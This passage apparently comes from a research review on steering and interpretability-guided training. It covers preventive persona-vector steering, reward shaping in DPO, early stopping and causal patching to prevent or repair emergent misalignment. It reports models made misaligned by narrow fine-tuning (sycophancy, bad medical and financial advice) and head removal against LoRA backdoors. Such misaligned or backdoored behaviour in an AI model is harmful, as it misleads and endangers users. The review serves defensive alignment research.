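Chen and colleagues' preventive steering looks like the opposite. It adds a "persona vector" (a difference-in-means vector for a character trait such as sycophancy) to the activations while the model trains on data that would teach the trait. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the model starts at a sycophancy level of 0 and the training responses call for a 3. Ordinary training would change the weights until they produced a 3. If the vector already supplies the 3, the weights don't need to change, and removing the vector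 after training returns the model to 0.

Both methods train the model with gradient descent and use interpretability only to supply a direction. If the direction captures only part of the trait, the model can still learn the rest.

A much simpler option is to stop training sooner. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models had learned 93% of the insecure-code task, on average, before emergent misalignment appeared. Choosing an earlier checkpoint avoided 71% of cases while keeping at least 90% of task performance. This independent paper did not replicate CAFT, but it judges that CAFT balances avoiding misalignment and keeping task performance even better. It also notes that CAFT requires interpretability work on each new model.

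*BLOCK-EM* (2026) takes even more work. It fine-tunes a model until it becomes misaligned, finds SAE features whose activity has shifted, and uses steering to test which of them can cause or repair the bad behaviour. It then repeats the fine-tuning from the original model, with a penalty on those features.

### Steering during post-training

Emergent misalignment experiments use small datasets that researchers built to make models misaligned. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, June 2026) tested related methods on Dolci, a large open dataset for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one.

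Their starting point is a standard result about training on rewards. The ideal trained model gives a response y the probability

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

where π₀ is the original model, r is the reward, and β limits how far the model can move. Suppose the reward is the sum of a part for helpfulness and an accidental part for flattery. Ordinary training teaches both. But if steering already makes flattering responses more likely by the right factor, only helpfulness is left to learn. Bhalla and colleagues call this "explaining away" the concept, and it covers preventive steering as a special case.

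The same reasoning suggests other methods. One can subtract a score s for the concept from the reward, which they call reward shaping:

r' = r − λs

One can also ask for the concept in the training prompts, or filter it out of the data.

They first tried these methods on traits they had planted in 5% of the training prompts, including overconfidence and a habit of bringing up goblins. Steering, reward shaping and prompting all substantially reduced the traits in Llama-3.1-8B. The steering result is the closest thing to a replication of preventive steering, since a different group got the same kind of result with difference-in-means vectors.

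Dolci itself was harder. Bhalla and colleagues compared SAE features on the preferred and rejected responses to predict what DPO would teach. Their predictions closely matched the changes in the trained model (R² = 0.9), and they found that some examples taught models to comply with harmful requests. They then tried to strengthen refusal of such requests in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

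Steering worked less well than they expected. In their first version, they steered the model on the preferred responses to amplify its learning of refusal, but the trained model responded less to the refusal vector. Recomputing the vector from the trained model reduced this effect but didn't eliminate it, so a change in the direction of refusal can't fully explain it. They suggest that training on the data pushed against the steering, which would have favored ways of counteracting the intervention.

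The second version steered towards refusal on the rejected responses. Some of these were refusals, which DPO was training the model to avoid. The refusal vector was meant to account for them so that the model wouldn't unlearn refusing. This version worked better than amplification and left the model more responsive to the vector.

Reward shaping was the most consistent method. It increased refusals of harmful requests while keeping much of the accuracy that DPO had added. Bhalla and colleagues think it helps that reward shaping changes the loss and lets training determine how the model adapts, whereas steering forces a change at a particular layer.

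None of the methods was very precise. Training against one formatting habit, such as bold text, also reduced others, such as tables. The researchers also targeted four narrower behaviours, including flattery in answers about physics. The best intervention reduced them on average, but the reduction was statistically significant only for invented web links. The researchers blame their assumption that concepts contribute to the reward independently, which is often false in real data.

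These experiments compare modified DPO with ordinary DPO, so they show what interpretability can add to training and don't rank steering against LoRA.

### Repairing a finished fine-tune

Steering can partly reverse misalignment caused by fine-tuning. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a Llama-3.3-70B model whose rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7% after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. Steering it towards honesty with a vector from the original model lowered the rate to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the method.

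More fine-tuning may work better than steering. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) compared the two on a Gemma3-4B model that a rank-128 LoRA had made misaligned. A second round of fine-tuning on harmless responses lowered the misalignment score to 40.8, compared with 50.4 for the best steering result, but neither method eliminated the misalignment.

In exploratory work from August 2026, one researcher repaired a harmful model more completely by using causal patching. The model was Qwen2.5-7B with a LoRA trained to give bad medical advice. The researcher ran it and the original Qwen on the same questions and copied activations from the original into the harmful model, one component at a time.

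The search covered 1,008 components (784 attention heads and 224 MLP slices). It kept the 200 that the LoRA had changed most, tested each one on multiple-choice medical questions, and then combined the best, rejecting any that hurt performance on easy science questions. It ended with 17 attention heads in layers 12 to 19. A language model then judged written answers to 36 new questions, without being told which method had produced each answer.

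| Model | Safe answers | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen | 30 | 1 |
| Harmful LoRA | 3 | 29 |
| With 17 heads copied from the original | 27 | 1 |
| With three safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 9 |
| With a single direction removed | 10 | 18 |
| With a prompt asking for caution | 10 | 23 |

The choice of heads seems to have mattered. On the multiple-choice questions, copying the 17 heads improved the model's preference for safe answers by 8.0, compared with 1.5 for copying 17 random components. But copying the selected heads also shifted the science score by 4.3, compared with 0.2 for the random components, so some of the effect may not be specific to medicine. The judge didn't see any written answers from the random version.

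The numbers come from one run per model, so the author trusts them less than the direction of each finding. On Llama-3.1-8B, the search found almost nothing until the author loosened one setting. The method then raised safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original Llama. The author doubts the method would work after full fine-tuning, because the two models' activations might no longer correspond. The paper does not compare the method with further safety training.

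Copying activations also requires keeping both models in memory. A developer who has the original model can use it instead, unless fine-tuning added something worth keeping. The experiment didn't test whether a useful skill would survive the repair.

Earlier attempts to locate bad behaviour in a few attention heads had mixed results. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) reports that one group removed about 3% of the heads from models with LoRA-trained backdoors. This cut the backdoor's success rate by over 90% in the best case, but the effect was inconsistent and didn't carry over to other types of backdoor.
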